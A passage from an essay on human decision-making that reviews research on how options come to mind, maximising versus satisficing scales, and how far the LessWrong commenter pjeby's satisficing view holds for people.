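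Johnson and Raab explain this by supposing that each idea brings similar ones to mind, so a player who starts with a good option gradually drifts away from it. This process suits an experienced player who has seen thousands of similar attacks and learned straight away which passes worked. It suits a tenant less well, because she may have rented only two or three homes, and if she starts by thinking of a flat, similarity will mostly lead her to other flats.

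So why do some options come to mind and not others? The most direct evidence comes from *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation* (2021), by Adam Morris, Jonathan Phillips, Karen Huang and Fiery Cushman. They ran nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States. They distinguished two kinds of value:

- A *cached* value is a stored impression of how well an option has worked in the past. Using it takes almost no effort, but it may not suit the present situation.
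- A *computed* value comes from thinking about what the option would bring here and now. It is more accurate but takes more effort.

To separate cached values from computed ones, the researchers let people learn that some options were worth more than others, then gave them a new decision in which those values were irrelevant. Options that had been valuable before still came to mind more easily, but people mostly used the new criterion to choose among the options they had thought of. They seemed to use cached values to draw up a short list and computed values to choose from it.

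Suppose, for example, that the tenant knows three kinds of home, and that a kind is twice as likely to come to mind for every extra 10 points of value it has had for her in the past.

| Kind of home | Past value | Relative weight | Chance of coming to mind first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 60 | 16 | 76% |
| Shared house | 40 | 4 | 19% |
| Hotel room | 20 | 1 | 5% |

She has now taken a job that will often take her away, and a shared house would suit her best. She still has only a 19% chance of thinking of one first. If she thinks of two kinds of home before choosing, the chance that a shared house is one of them rises to 81%, and she will then pick it because she judges both by her present needs. A little more thought therefore greatly improves her chance of choosing well among the kinds of home she already knows. But a houseboat isn't in the table, even with a weight of zero, so she wouldn't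 find it even if she went through every row.

The experiments by Morris and colleagues have the same limit. Participants had already learned the options they would later need, so the experiments test which known options occur to people. The chess and handball players were also choosing from familiar kinds of move. None of these studies shows how people think of a new kind of option.

In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (2015), Johannes Siebert and Ralph Keeney found that participants produced more and better options when they used their own objectives as prompts. The tenant might ask where she could find quiet, low rent and a view of the water, instead of which flats are available. That could lead her to the canal even though no flat is there. This approach would help the tenant who already knows about houseboats more than the newcomer, who would have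 to combine the ideas of a boat and a home herself.

### Maximisers and satisficers

In the ice cream exchange on LessWrong, one participant claimed to be a maximiser, so pjeby may have been right about some people and wrong about others. Barry Schwartz and colleagues tried to measure this difference in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (2002). Their scale had 13 statements on topics such as having high standards, switching between television channels in case something better is on, and finding it hard to choose a film. High scorers counted as maximisers and low scorers as satisficers.

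In seven samples totalling more than 1,700 participants, higher scores went with more regret and depression, and with less happiness and life satisfaction. Maximisers were also less satisfied with things they had bought and more likely to compare themselves with other people. In a later study, *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz followed students looking for their first job after university. The maximisers got starting salaries about 20% higher than the satisficers' but felt worse about the process and the result.

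These correlations don't show that maximising is bad for people. An anxious person might search for longer because she is anxious. Later researchers also questioned what the scale measures. *Are Maximizers Really Unhappy?*, a 2008 paper by Dalia Diab, Michael Gillespie and Scott Highhouse, introduced a new scale that concentrated on the wish for the best option. Scores on it had much weaker links with unhappiness. Other studies found that the statements in the original scale fell into three groups, about high standards, searching through alternatives and finding decisions difficult. The last two account for most of the connection with low well-being, and a person can find decisions painful without wanting the best of everything.

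In *On the Meaning and Measurement of Maximization* (2016), Nathan Cheek and Schwartz reviewed the many existing scales. They proposed separating the *goal* of getting the best from the *strategy* of searching through many alternatives, and leaving out difficulty and regret, which they regarded as possible results of maximising. These changes are sensible, but even the improved measures have little to do with expected utility. Someone who can't stop changing channels isn't maximising expected utility, because an optimal searcher stops when another look is no longer likely to be worth the effort. Someone who wants the best can also be unaware of some options, as when a high scorer views every flat in the city but never thinks of living on a boat.

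### How far was pjeby right about people?

pjeby was right about limited search. Students with no time limit still failed to choose the largest amount on the screen, and business owners committed large sums after considering a few sites. The evidence for thresholds is also good, although it supports Simon's standards better than pjeby's tolerances. A student who stops at a $12 sum has a standard for the options she inspects. We can't tell from this whether she monitors her feelings and acts when one goes out of range, as perceptual control theory claims.

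pjeby went too far in denying that people maximise in any natural sense. Caplin's students nearly always moved to a better sum when they switched, and Artinger and colleagues report that people generally choose the best of the options they have observed. The model that seems to fit best has two parts. Past value and similarity bring a few options to mind, and the person then compares them by her present needs or takes the first that meets her standard. A utility function can describe the comparison quite well in many cases. The process that brings the options to mind needs a model of its own, and the best-tested one covers only options the person already knows.
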